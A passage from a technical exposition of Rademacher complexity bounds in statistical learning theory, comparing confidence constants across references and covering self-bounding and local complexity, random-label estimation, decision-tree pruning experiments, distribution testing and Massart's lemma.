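| 100 | 0.078 | 0.181 |

Structural risk minimisation picks the classifier with the smallest sum of training error, complexity term and confidence term. Because the classes are nested, one could instead apply the bound once, to H₁₀₀, with the full δ, but then the bound for a classifier with a single label change would include the complexity term for all of H₁₀₀.

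In the extreme case, each class holds one classifier. If a prefix-free binary code (one in which no codeword begins another) describes h in |h| bits, we can give h the weight 2^(−|h|), and the margin becomes √((|h| + ln(2/δ))/(2m)). A threshold with an 8-bit description has a margin of 0.024, and one with a 32-bit description has a margin of 0.042. The expected-complexity bound adds 0.028 for any threshold, so the code helps only if a threshold with a short description fits the data.

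The guarantee depends on fixing the code before seeing the sample, not on any property of short descriptions. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that another code could give the long-winded classifier three bits and the simple one 100,000. That code would also yield a valid bound, so the result doesn't prove Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true.

### One application of McDiarmid's inequality

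Koltchinskii's single application of McDiarmid's inequality, to the difference

D(S) = Φ(S) − 2R̂_S(G),

avoids dividing δ and lowers the confidence term to 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), or 0.037 in the running example. A term of 0.01 then takes 135,000 examples instead of 166,000. So the formula that holds only at confidence 1 − 2δ by Dekel and Huang's argument does hold at 1 − δ, but for a different reason.

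The constant 3, which comes from a change in D(S) of at most 3/m per example, is still larger than necessary. The limit of 1/m on the change in R̂_S(G) holds for each pattern of signs separately, whereas the complexity is an average over signs. Fix all the signs except σᵢ, and let a(h) be the sum of σⱼh(xⱼ) over the other examples. Averaging over σᵢ gives

½ [ sup_h (a(h) + h(xᵢ)) + sup_h (a(h) − h(xᵢ)) ].

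This lies between sup_h a(h) and sup_h a(h) + 1, and neither bound depends on xᵢ. Replacing xᵢ therefore changes R̂_S(H) = 2R̂_S(G) by at most 1/m instead of 2/m. D(S) then changes by at most 2/m, and the confidence term falls to 2√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), or 0.0245.

### Why textbooks print different constants

Three standard references give confidence terms that differ by a factor of almost ten at the same m and δ. The last column uses m = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and the 0-1 loss.

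| Source | Complexity measure | Confidence term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Mendelson | expected complexity | √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) | 0.012 |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | expected complexity | √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) | 0.027 |
| Bartlett and Mendelson | maximum discrepancy | 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) | 0.037 |
| *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* | empirical complexity | 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) | 0.041 |
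| Bartlett and Mendelson, general losses | expected complexity | √(8 ln(2/δ)/m) | 0.054 |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | empirical complexity | 4√(2 ln(4/δ)/m) | 0.118 |

Part of the spread reflects a real difference between the bounds, since those that use an expected complexity need no allowance for estimating it. The rest comes from differences between the proofs. The bounds in *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* (the chapter by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar) and in the last row of the table apply to the same quantity and use the same complexity term, yet one value is almost three times the other.

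Three changes reduce the term from 0.118 to 0.041. First, the proof in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David supports a constant of 3 where the theorem has 4, which gives 0.089. Second, they assume only that the loss has absolute value at most c, which would require c = 1 for the 0-1 loss. Subtracting ½ from every loss, as in the application of the Lean theorem, allows c = ½ and halves the term to 0.044. Third, they use the two-sided form of McDiarmid's inequality for each of two events, which produces the 4 in ln(4/δ). The one-sided form is enough and gives 0.041.

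Bartlett and Mendelson's 0.054 has a similar origin. Their general theorem covers any loss between 0 and 1, and they first subtract from each loss its value at the prediction 0. The shifted losses can range from −1 to 1, which doubles the effect of replacing one example, and the subtracted average needs a separate allowance. Applying McDiarmid's inequality before the subtraction would have reduced 0.054 to 0.012 without changing the complexity term.

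All six bounds are valid, so a reader may use whichever is smallest for their complexity measure. For a threshold with 8% training error, the two textbook bounds that use empirical complexity limit the true error to 21.4% and 13.7%.

### The self-bounding property

McDiarmid's inequality uses only the largest possible effect of one example. For most classes, most examples affect the complexity much less than that. Let Z = mR̂_S(H), and let Zᵢ be the same quantity computed without example i. The averaging argument above shows that

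0 ≤ Z − Zᵢ ≤ 1.

The differences also have a limited total:

Σᵢ (Z − Zᵢ) ≤ Z.

To see this, fix the signs and let h* be the classifier that attains the supremum. Leaving out example i lowers the supremum by at most σᵢh*(xᵢ), and these amounts sum to the supremum itself. Averaging over signs gives the inequality. A non-negative function with these two properties is called self-bounding. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart proved in 2000 that such a function, if its arguments are independent, satisfies

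P[Z ≤ E Z − t] ≤ exp(−t² / (2 E Z)).

McDiarmid's inequality with changes of at most 1 has m/2 in the denominator instead of 2 E Z. For thresholds at m = 10,000, E Z is about 159, so 2 E Z is about 317, while m/2 is 5,000.

Since E Z = mR_m(H), the inequality contains the unknown expected complexity on both sides. Solving the quadratic gives, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

R_m(H) ≤ R̂_S(H) + L/m + √((L/m)² + 2L·R̂_S(H)/m), where L = ln(2/δ).

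The last two terms add up to 0.0038 in the running example. Bounding the fluctuation of Φ(S) uses the other half of δ and adds 0.0136, so the total confidence term is 0.017. Reducing this total to 0.01 now requires about 27,000 examples, a sixth of the number in the first table.

The form of the inequality in *Sharper convergence bounds of Monte Carlo Rademacher Averages through Self-Bounding functions* (Pellegrina, 2021) gives a total of 0.019, while the form in *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) gives 0.017. The difference again comes from centring. Pellegrina scales by the full width of the loss range, which is 1, whereas Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson first subtract the midpoint and scale by half the width.

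The refinement requires independent examples and a bounded loss, as McDiarmid's inequality does. It also requires the exact average over signs or an upper bound on it, so an estimate from a few random draws needs a further allowance for error. The refinement helps only if the class is fairly simple, because McDiarmid's inequality with changes of 1/m is at least as good when R_m(H) is above ¼. *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (2019) instead replaces the second use of McDiarmid's inequality with a direct estimate of the expected complexity.

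Most of what remains is the 0.0136 for Φ(S). Pellegrina also proves a weaker self-bounding property for Φ(S), but for the 0-1 loss the resulting bound improves on McDiarmid's inequality only if every classifier in H has a true error above 75%. Reducing the 0.0136 in useful cases requires information about the variance of the losses.

### Local Rademacher complexity

A classifier with true error R has a 0-1 loss with variance R(1 − R), which is small when R is small. Hoeffding's inequality ignores this. For one classifier fixed in advance, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, to show that with probability at least 1 − δ

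R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √(2R̂(h) ln(1/δ)/m) + 4 ln(1/δ)/m.

At m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.0081 for a training error of 8%, 0.0036 for 1% and 0.0012 for zero, where only the term of order 1/m remains. Hoeffding's margin is 0.0122 in all three cases.

Extending this to a whole class is harder, because H usually contains bad classifiers whose losses have large variance. Local Rademacher complexity leaves them out. It is the complexity of G_r, the losses of those classifiers in H whose true error is at most r. For this smaller class, Bartlett and colleagues derive from an inequality of Talagrand that, for any α > 0, the largest excess of true error over training error is at most

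2(1 + α)R_m(G_r) + √(2r ln(1/δ)/m) + (1/3 + 1/α) ln(1/δ)/m,

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The first two terms both shrink with r. Suppose some threshold t* makes no errors. Then another threshold t errs exactly on the inputs between t and t*, and if its true error is at most r, about rm or fewer sample points lie there. A sum of rm random signs is typically of size √(rm), and dividing by m gives √(r/m). A fuller calculation, which allows for thresholds on both sides of t*, gives R_m(G_r) ≤ 1.13√(r/m). For r = 0.01 this bound is 0.0011, compared with 0.0079 for the losses of all thresholds. With α = ½, the whole expression is 0.0065, whereas the global bound adds 0.028.

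Nobody knows beforehand whether the trained classifier will belong to G_r, so Bartlett and colleagues cover all values of r at once by scaling down each loss according to its variance. Their result uses a function ψ(r) that is at least R_m(G_r) for every r and for which ψ(r)/√r never increases as r grows. The equation ψ(r) = r then has exactly one positive solution, the fixed point r*. If ψ(r) = 1.13√(r/m), then r* = 1.27/m. The fixed point is therefore of order 1/m, even though the local complexity at a fixed r falls only as 1/√m.

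Their guarantee for losses between 0 and 1 is that, for any fixed K > 1 and with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ (K/(K − 1))·R̂(h) + 704K·r* + (11 + 26K) ln(1/δ)/m.

The constants are large. For a threshold with no training errors, K can be arbitrarily close to 1, which makes the right-hand side about 1,007/m at δ = 0.05. The expected-complexity bound gives 2.82/√m.

| Examples m | Local bound | Expected-complexity bound |
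|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| 128,000 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

If the training error is not zero, K also affects how much it contributes to the bound. Setting K = 2 doubles the training error term, while K = 10 raises it by only a ninth but multiplies 704r* by ten.

Using this bound requires a limit on R_m(G_r), which depends on the unknown distribution. Bartlett and colleagues also give a version computable from the sample. It selects classifiers by training error and uses the empirical complexity of the class after adding each loss multiplied by every factor between 0 and 1. Its ψ(r) is 20 times the local empirical complexity plus a constant times x/m, where the confidence level is 1 − 3exp(−x). The final bound contains 6K times the fixed point r*, which is easy to find by starting at r = 1 and applying ψ repeatedly. If r* is 0.001, ten steps give a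 value within 1% of it.

The additive constant in ψ is 31 in the general theorem but 13 and 26 in two corollaries for classification, so 31 is the safe choice. With 31, the computable local bound on the true error of a perfect threshold near the middle of the 10,000 points is at least 0.76, while the global empirical-complexity bound is 0.057. The local bound needs at least about 1.8 million examples to be smaller than the global one. Bartlett and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants, and the local bound is useful for proving the rate.

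The fast rate also requires the best classifier to have a very small error. If the lowest true error in H is L*, the theorem bounds the true error of the trained classifier by L* + c(√(L*r*) + r*) for some constant c. When L* is a fixed positive number, the √(L*r*) term dominates and the rate returns to 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors.

Localising around the best classifier h* instead of around zero error can sometimes recover the fast rate. The analysis then uses the difference between the loss of h and the loss of h*, and it works if the variance of this difference is at most a constant B times the excess error R(h) − R(h*). Mammen and Tsybakov identified conditions of this kind for classification. Suppose that the threshold t* gives the correct label except that noise flips each label with probability 8%. A threshold t then has true error 0.08 + 0.84p, where p is the probability that an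 input falls between t and t*. The two losses differ only on those inputs, so the variance of the difference is at most p, while the excess error is 0.84p. The condition therefore holds with B = 1/0.84 ≈ 1.19, and the excess error of the trained threshold falls at the rate 1/m.

The gap between training error and true error falls more slowly than that. Even for t*, which is fixed in advance, the training error on 10,000 examples varies around 8% with a standard deviation of 0.0027, and that standard deviation shrinks only as 1/√m.

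## Computing the empirical Rademacher term with random labels

The empirical-complexity bound contains two quantities that depend on the data, the training error and R̂_S(H). A program that can minimise training error over H can compute both. To see why, fix a pattern of signs and treat σᵢ as the label of xᵢ. A classifier that gets a fraction e of the random labels wrong then has (1/m) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) = (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. The supremum over H comes from the classifier with the smallest error, and averaging over the signs gives

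R̂_S(H) = 1 − 2 E_σ[ min over h in H of (1/m) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ σᵢ] ].

For thresholds on two points, the smallest errors under the four sign patterns are 0, 0, 0 and ½. Their average is 1/8, so the complexity is 1 − 2 × 1/8 = 0.75, as found earlier. A class that fits every random labelling, as large neural networks can, has complexity 1.

The identity leads to a simple procedure:

1. Discard the true labels and give each of the m inputs a label of −1 or +1 by tossing a fair coin.
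2. Find the classifier in H with the smallest error on these labels, and record that error.
3. Repeat both steps k times with fresh coins.
4. Average the k errors, double the average and subtract the result from 1.

*Model selection using Rademacher Penalization* (Lozano, 2000) and *Learning Small Trees and Graphs that Generalize* (Kääriäinen, 2004) describe a variant that flips each true label with probability ½, so the resulting labels are also fair coin tosses. Both use the 0-1 losses with an absolute value, which requires a second minimisation with every random label reversed.

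The average over signs is a finite sum over all 2^m sign vectors, and Sonoda and colleagues define it that way in Lean. This suits a formal proof, but for m = 10,000 the sum has about 10^3010 terms. In practice, one needs either a class simple enough for an exact calculation or a sample of sign vectors.

### An exact calculation for thresholds

With the points sorted from left to right, let S_j be the sum of the first j signs, with S₀ = 0. A threshold that labels the first j points −1 and the rest +1 has Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) = S_m − 2S_j, so the best threshold cuts where the running sum is lowest. For the signs +, −, −, +, +, the running sums are 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1. The minimum comes after the third point, and a cut there matches four of the five signs, an error of 0.2. The formula gives (1 + 2)/5 = 0.6, which equals 1 − 2 × 0.2.

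The running sum is a symmetric random walk. S_m averages to zero, and the minimum has the same distribution as minus the maximum, so

m R̂_S(H) = 2 E[ max over j of S_j ].

The reflection principle gives this mean. Take a walk that reaches height r and finishes below it, and mirror the part after its first visit to r. The mirrored walk finishes above r, and the two walks are equally likely. Hence P(max ≥ r) = P(S_m ≥ r) + P(S_m > r), and summing over r = 1, 2, … gives E[max] = E|S_m| − ½P(S_m ≠ 0). For even m, let p be the probability that the walk ends at zero, which is the number of ways to choose m/2 items from m, divided by 2^m. Then E|S_m| = mp, and

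R̂_S(H) = 2p − (1 − p)/m.

With m = 2, p is ½ and the formula gives 0.75. For large m, p is close to √(2/(πm)), so R̂_S(H) ≈ 2√(2/(πm)). At m = 10,000, the approximation gives 0.0160 and the exact formula gives 0.0159. The best threshold gets about 4,921 of 10,000 random labels wrong on average, 79 fewer than the 5,000 expected from guessing.

For most classes the term depends on where the points lie, although for thresholds on distinct points it does not. Kääriäinen gives the extreme case of a distribution concentrated on a single point. The class of all functions then produces only two labellings of the sample, and its complexity is E|S_m|/m, or 0.008 at m = 10,000, compared with 1 on distinct points.

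### The bound for a threshold with 5% training error

Suppose that the chosen threshold misclassifies 500 of the 10,000 points. With δ = 0.05, the empirical-complexity bound limits its true error to

0.05 + 0.0159 + 0.0407 = 0.1066,

or about 10.7%. Of the 5.7 percentage points added to the training error, the confidence term accounts for 4.1. The sharper confidence terms derived earlier therefore make a visible difference:

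| Bound at δ = 0.05 | Confidence term | Limit on true error |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical complexity, standard form | 0.041 | 10.7% |
| Empirical complexity, one application of McDiarmid's inequality | 0.024 | 9.0% |
| Empirical complexity, self-bounding property | 0.017 | 8.3% |
| Expected complexity | 0.012 | 7.8% |

All four rows use a complexity term of 0.0159.

### How many draws are enough

For richer classes, the average over k random labellings has to stand in for the exact one, as Bartlett and colleagues proposed for their expected discrepancy. Call this estimate R̂ᵏ. With the sample fixed, it depends on km independent signs, and reversing one of them changes it by at most 2/(km). McDiarmid's inequality then gives

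P[ R̂_S(H) ≥ R̂ᵏ + ε ] ≤ exp(−kmε²/2).

Pellegrina gives the general form, which replaces 2 with 2z² for functions with absolute value at most z. The margin at 95% confidence is √(2 ln 20/(km)). Because it depends on the product km, even a few draws give a small margin when the sample is large.

The inequality is conservative for thresholds. A theorem of Pitman on random walks implies that a single draw has approximately the same distribution as the length of a vector with three independent normal coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m. At m = 10,000, a draw has mean 0.016 and standard deviation 0.0067, and 90% of draws fall between 0.006 and 0.028.

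| Draws k | Guaranteed margin, 95% | Actual standard deviation for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0245 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.0077 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0024 | 0.0007 |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |

Part of δ must also cover the Monte Carlo error. One can assign δ/3 each to this error, the fluctuation of Φ(S) and the fluctuation of the complexity. With 100 draws, this raises the limit for the threshold with 5% training error from 10.7% to about 11.2%.

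Handling all the fluctuations together costs less. The single application of McDiarmid's inequality to Φ(S) − R̂_S(H), with a change of at most 2/m per example, extends to the estimated complexity. Given the sample, R̂ᵏ varies around R̂_S(H) with changes of at most 2/(km) per sign. The exponential-moment bound in the proof of McDiarmid's inequality applies first to the signs with the sample held fixed and then to the sample, and the squared changes add up to (4/m)(1 + 1/k). With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the signs, every h in H therefore satisfies

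R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + R̂ᵏ + 2√((1 + 1/k) ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

The last term is 0.0346 for one draw, 0.0257 for ten and 0.0246 for a hundred, compared with 0.0245 for the exact average. Using more than ten draws reduces the term only slightly further. With a hundred draws, the limit for the threshold is about 9.0%.

Even a single draw of random signs gives a valid bound, with a smaller confidence term than the standard theorem's 0.041. Bartlett and Mendelson proved in 2002 that one sample and one sign pattern suffice to estimate the expected complexity. In the convention used here, the estimate is off by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−mε²/2). They state the same limit for the exact average over signs, although averaging reduces the effect of one example and would support 2 exp(−2mε²). At m = 10,000 and 95% confidence, their one-draw margin is 0.027, which is larger than the complexity of thresholds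 but small for a class with complexity 0.3.

A single draw gives a looser bound with the uncentred losses. Kääriäinen's bound adds twice the one-draw penalty and a confidence term of 5√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), or 0.068 in the running example. With these losses, twice the penalty includes the average of the random signs, which does not depend on H but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.01 at m = 10,000.

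The signs must be independent of the sample, and whoever draws them has to keep the result even if it is large. Reporting the smallest value from a hundred sign patterns would typically give about 0.003 for thresholds instead of 0.016.

### Fewer draws for classes with small errors

The limit exp(−kmε²/2) allows for functions as variable as fair coin tosses. Pellegrina replaces this worst case with a quantity that anyone can compute from the sample: the largest average of f(zᵢ)² over the class, called the empirical wimpy variance, σ̂². With ẑ for the largest absolute value of any function on the sample, the limit becomes

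exp( −kmε² / (4(ẑ R̂_S(F) + σ̂²)) ), for ε up to R̂_S(F).

For functions with values ±1, both ẑ and σ̂² equal 1, and the denominator is at least 4 instead of 2, so the result is worse than the standard one. The same holds for the losses of all thresholds, because on most samples some threshold has a large training error.

The improvement appears in the restricted classes used in local Rademacher complexity. For 0-1 losses, σ̂² is the largest training error in the class. Suppose the class contains only the thresholds with training error at most 1%, and their losses have an estimated complexity of 0.0011. With m = 10,000 and ten draws, Pellegrina's fully empirical version adds 0.0012 at 95% confidence, while the standard inequality adds 0.0039 even after centring the losses. The standard inequality would need about 100 draws to add as little as Pellegrina's version.

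Pellegrina also treats the case of a single draw separately, using an inequality of Bousquet. The resulting bound depends on the true wimpy variance, for which the paper gives an upper confidence limit computable from the same sample. These results matter most when finding each supremum takes a lot of computation. In pattern mining, for example, each function indicates whether a record contains a given pattern, and Pellegrina and colleagues had earlier used a branch-and-bound search to find the supremum over all patterns.

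### When the minimisation is hard

For thresholds, each draw takes one pass over the sorted sample. Half-spaces, which label a point by which side of a hyperplane it lies on, are much harder. In the plane, they produce about 100 million different labellings of 10,000 points in general position, so a computer can try them all. In ten dimensions, they produce more than 10³³, which is too many to try.

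Linear programming quickly finds a half-space that makes no errors, if one exists. With random labels, one rarely exists when the sample is much larger than the dimension, so the task becomes finding the half-space with the fewest errors. Kääriäinen notes that an efficient algorithm for this would contradict the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP. Bartlett and Mendelson also call the optimisation hard for interesting classes.

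That hardness result concerns labels chosen by an adversary, but the Rademacher term requires a solution only for typical random labels, so the result does not prove that estimating the term is hard. In 2004 Kääriäinen called this a major open question, because nobody knew a general way to evaluate the term, even approximately, other than minimising error.

A small change in a class can determine whether an efficient algorithm can minimize error over it. Pruning a decision tree means replacing some of its branches with single leaves, and a linear-time algorithm finds the pruning with the fewest errors. Branching programs resemble decision trees but let several paths lead to the same node. Nock, Elomaa and Kääriäinen proved that, under a standard complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm for pruning branching programs keeps the error within a factor of log^(1−c) d of the minimum, for any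 c > 0, where d is the number of binary attributes.

The Rademacher term is easy to compute for some large classes. Bartlett and Mendelson point out that a weighted average of classifiers never correlates better with a sign pattern than the best classifier in the average does. The real-valued scores of all weighted votes over thresholds therefore have the same complexity as the thresholds, 0.0159. This value does not apply to the classifiers obtained by taking the sign of each score, which form a much richer class.

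Training programs for hard classes usually rely on heuristics, which can miss the minimum error and so make the complexity term too small. Each percentage point by which the search misses the minimum lowers the term by two percentage points. Suppose the best half-space gets 40% of the random labels wrong, so the true value for that draw is 0.20. A local search that stops at 43% gives 0.14. The resulting limit on true error is 6 percentage points too low, and the stated confidence no longer holds.

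A trainer that cannot fit random labels can still overfit the real ones, so the heuristic's result may not measure the complexity that matters. For example, suppose a trainer returns the memorising classifier if more than 60% of the labels are positive, and otherwise the classifier that always predicts −1. Suppose also that 70% of the true labels are positive and the inputs are uniform over a region of the plane. On random labels, the share of positives stays near 50%, so the trainer gets about half of them wrong and the estimated complexity is about zero. On the real labels, it has no training errors. The formula would limit the true error to about 4%, but the classifier is wrong on 70% of new points.

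A safe method may overestimate the Rademacher term but must not underestimate it. If L is a lower bound on the smallest error, then 1 − 2L is an upper bound on the value for that draw of labels. Integer-programming solvers produce both a lower bound and a best solution so far as they run. If a solver stops with a solution at 43% error and a proof that no half-space gets below 38%, the valid figure is 1 − 2(0.38) = 0.24. An algorithm proven to come within η of the minimum error also works if 2η is added to the value computed from its solution. Two other options are to minimise over a larger class that contains H, since enlarging a class never lowers its complexity, or to replace the computation with a closed-form upper bound.

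### Choosing the number of intervals

Lozano tested the penalty on a problem where exact minimisation is fast. The inputs were uniform on [0, 1], and the true label changed at 99 equally spaced points. Noise flipped each label with probability 20%. The class F_d contained all classifiers with at most d label changes, and an algorithm by Kearns, Mansour, Ng and Ron found the best member in O(m log m) time. Lozano had chosen the target, so the true error of every selected classifier was known exactly.

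Lozano compared three methods for choosing d. The first minimised the sum of the training error and a single-draw Rademacher penalty. The second, Vapnik's Guaranteed Risk Minimisation (GRM), used a penalty that depends only on d, m and the training error, in a form that had done well on this problem before. The third, a simple form of cross-validation, held out 10% of the sample and chose the d with the lowest error on that part. Lozano ran ten trials at each sample size from 50 to 2,000, in steps of 50.

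| Comparison | Smaller samples | Larger samples |
|---|---|---|
| Rademacher penalty against GRM | lower true error from 50 to 1,300 | almost equal above 1,300 |
| Rademacher penalty against cross-validation | similar below 900 | lower true error above 900 |

At m = 1,000, the Rademacher method selected about 100 label changes, close to the true number, while GRM selected fewer. For a very rich class, with 600 label changes allowed and no training errors, GRM's penalty at m = 1,000 is 1.2, which is larger than any error rate. The Rademacher penalty cannot exceed the share of the more common sign, about one half.

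The experiment supports the penalty as a way of ranking classes, but it does not test the bound. Lozano's rule omits the confidence term and adds the penalty once instead of twice, so the sum it minimises is not an upper bound on true error. For classes with up to about 200 label changes, which include the ones chosen, GRM's penalty was closer than the Rademacher penalty to the gap between training error and true error. The evidence comes from a single target with ten trials per sample size, and the cross-validation used one split instead of several.

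### Decision trees

Practical applications need a useful class whose error can be minimised exactly. Unrestricted decision trees are not directly suitable because they can fit any labels on distinct points, which makes their complexity 1. Kääriäinen, Malinen and Elomaa (2004) therefore applied the penalty to the pruning stage in *Selective Rademacher Penalization and Reduced Error Pruning of Decision Trees*, which they describe as the first use of Rademacher penalties on a class of practical significance.

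The method first splits the labelled data at random into a growing sample and a pruning sample. Any algorithm may grow a tree on the growing sample, and H is the set of all prunings of that tree. H does not depend on the pruning sample, so it counts as fixed for the bound. Reduced error pruning then works upwards from the leaves, and at each node it keeps the branches below only if they make fewer errors on the pruning sample than the best single leaf. This gives the pruning with the smallest error on that sample. Two more runs of reduced error pruning, one on random labels and one on their complements, give the penalty.

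A pruning gives the same label to all examples that reach the same leaf of the original tree. If that tree has L leaves and there are m pruning examples, the complexity is at most about √(2L/(πm)), even if each leaf's label can be chosen freely. With 10,000 pruning examples, this limit is 0.08 for 100 leaves and 0.25 for 1,000. The error bound is useful only when the growing stage produces a fairly small tree that has an accurate pruning.

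Kääriäinen and colleagues also tried a selective version, whose class contains only the prunings that are accurate on the growing data. This makes H smaller without using the pruning sample. They also extended the method to more than two classes, where a random sign either keeps the label y or replaces it with "any class except y". On real data sets, their bounds were informative and tighter than bounds that do not depend on the distribution.

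Even so, in the experiments in Kääriäinen's thesis, the Rademacher bounds were well above the bounds from a separate test set on every data set. Much of the gap comes from the confidence term. With 1,000 pruning examples and δ = 0.05, the thesis's term of 5√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) is 0.21, while its test-set bound adds only 0.043. Treating the sample and signs jointly would lower the first term to 0.11.

The thesis also uses the penalty to decide when to stop collecting data. The learner doubles the sample until the one-draw penalty falls below a chosen ε. Because the stopping point depends on the data, a bound that holds at each fixed sample size may fail there. Kääriäinen adapts an argument by Koltchinskii and colleagues to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every gap between training error and true error is below 5ε when sampling stops. The first sample must contain more than (4/ε²) ln(4/δ)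 examples. For ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 7,000 examples, and the gap is only guaranteed to be below 25 percentage points, which is a loose bound.

Elomaa and Kääriäinen tried this on two-level decision trees, for which an exact algorithm exists. On Adult, a set of census records, they estimated that about 60,000 examples were needed, while a bound based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a combinatorial measure of the class, required about 2,623,000. Both figures exceed the roughly 8,000 examples that an earlier study by Provost, Jensen and Oates had found enough for a more complex kind of tree. That study extrapolated learning curves and gave no guarantee.

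### Using the term to test a distribution

More recent work uses the empirical complexity to decide whether to trust a sample. In testable learning, introduced by Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, a learner may refuse to answer if the inputs do not look like draws from a reference distribution, such as a Gaussian. If it does answer, its classifier must have nearly the lowest true error in H, whatever the actual distribution. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, proved that the Rademacher complexity under the reference distribution determines how many examples testable learning needs. A learner that may assume the reference distribution can sometimes succeed with fewer examples, even when some classifiers in H still have training errors far from their true errors.

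Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, build a test from the Rademacher complexity itself. The test decides whether an unknown distribution P equals a reference distribution or whether some function in a fixed class F has averages under the two that differ by more than ε. In their example, the data are medical features of patients with a disease, and each function in F is a small decision tree that picks out a subgroup. The test should detect any such subgroup that is clearly more common among the patients than in the reference population.

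The method's main procedure takes m + C ln(1/δ)/ε² examples from P, for some constant C, and computes the empirical complexity of F on them. If the result exceeds ε/2, the procedure rejects. Otherwise it accepts and returns the sample, with a guarantee that every function in F has a sample average within ε of its true average. If the expected complexity under P is at most ε/4, the procedure accepts with high probability. The user need not assume that P has low complexity, because the procedure checks this on the sample. To compare P with the reference, Bun and colleagues run the procedure at accuracy ε/4, which requires a complexity of at most ε/16 under the reference distribution.

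They also prove that if the complexity at sample size m exceeds 4ε, every such test needs at least on the order of √m examples. The proof splits m reference points into two groups by random signs. Because the complexity is high, some function in F has clearly different averages on the two groups, so at least one group differs from the reference by more than ε. A tester that draws points at random from that group will see no repeats until it has drawn about √m points, and until then the draws look exactly like reference data. Testing does take fewer examples than learning for some classes, such as unions of k intervals, where testing takes on the order of √k examples and learning takes on the order of k.

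These results concern the number of examples needed, not computing time. A heuristic that understates the complexity would make the test accept samples it should reject, just as it would invalidate the error bound. Bun and colleagues leave open which classes have efficient tests. They suggest adapting refutation complexity, a measure that replaces Rademacher complexity when learning must be computationally efficient. Refuting means efficiently recognising that labels are random, instead of finding the classifier that fits them best.

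Assumptions about the inputs help for half-spaces. Gollakota and colleagues give a testable learner for Gaussian inputs in d dimensions that runs in time d^Õ(1/ε²), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in d for fixed ε, but the exponent is on the order of 100 at ε = 0.1. The learner checks that averages of low-degree polynomials on the sample are close to their Gaussian values, which ensures that polynomial regression will work. It does not compute the Rademacher term.

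Some other classes of real-valued functions do not require the hard search. *Learning Graded Sparse Mechanisms* (2026) uses the classical empirical bound for functions that change no faster than their input. If equally many signs are positive and negative, the supremum over these functions depends on the smallest total distance needed to move the positively signed points onto the negatively signed ones, which a linear program can compute exactly. Statisticians also use this distance to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. The bound applies to smooth losses, so bounding 0-1 error requires a further step.

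*On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (2026) takes such a step for models that users adapt to a new task by changing the inputs and relabelling the outputs. It bounds the excess of a smooth loss over its lowest possible value by a quantity computed from the sample plus a concentration term. The result carries over to 0-1 error when the smooth loss is calibrated, meaning that driving its excess to zero also drives the excess 0-1 error to zero. The proof uses a two-sided empirical Rademacher bound for each of three function classes. Each side fails with probability at most δ′, so the total for one class is 2δ′. Both sides rely on the same complexity estimate, so counting its failure only once would lower the total to 1.5δ′.

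## Bounding the empirical Rademacher term by formula

An upper bound given by a formula avoids the search for the classifier that best fits random labels. It can also be computed before any data exist, which is necessary when deciding how many examples to label. If the formula holds for every sample, it also bounds the expected complexity R_m(H), so the smaller confidence term applies, which is 0.012 in the running example.

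### Massart's lemma

On a fixed sample, a class affects the complexity only through the labellings it produces, and there are finitely many of these. Massart's lemma concerns any finite set A of vectors with m coordinates, none longer than r:

E_σ[ max over a in A of (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢaᵢ ] ≤ r√(2 ln|A|) / m.

To prove it, let Z be the maximum of Σ σᵢaᵢ over A, and take any t > 0. The exponential function is convex, so exp(t E Z) ≤ E exp(tZ). Since exp(tZ) is the largest of the |A| numbers exp(t Σ σᵢaᵢ), it is at most their sum. For a single vector a, the signs are independent, so the average of exp(t Σ σᵢaᵢ) is the product of the m factors (exp(taᵢ) + exp(−taᵢ))/2. Each factor is at most exp(t²aᵢ²/2), and the product is therefore at most exp(t²r²/2). Summing over A and taking logarithms gives

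E Z ≤ ln|A|/t + tr²/2.

The choice t = √(2 ln|A|)/r makes the right-hand side equal to r√(2 ln|A|), and dividing by m finishes the proof.

A vector of m labels ±1 has length √m. If H produces N different labellings of the sample, then

R̂_S(H) ≤ √(2 ln N / m).

Thresholds can label 10,000 distinct points in 10,001 ways, so the formula gives a bound of 0.043. If the inputs are ages in whole years from 0 to 99, there are at most 101 labellings, and the bound falls to 0.030. For a class that produces all 2^m labellings, the bound is 1.18, which is useless because the gap between the two errors never exceeds 1, as Sutherland points out in *CPSC 532D — Statistical Learning Theory* (2022).

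### Growth function and VC dimension

The growth function Π_H(m) is the largest number of labellings that H produces on any m points. Replacing N by Π_H(m) gives a bound that depends on neither the sample nor the distribution. Finding Π_H(m) for every m is laborious for most classes, so the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces it with a single number.

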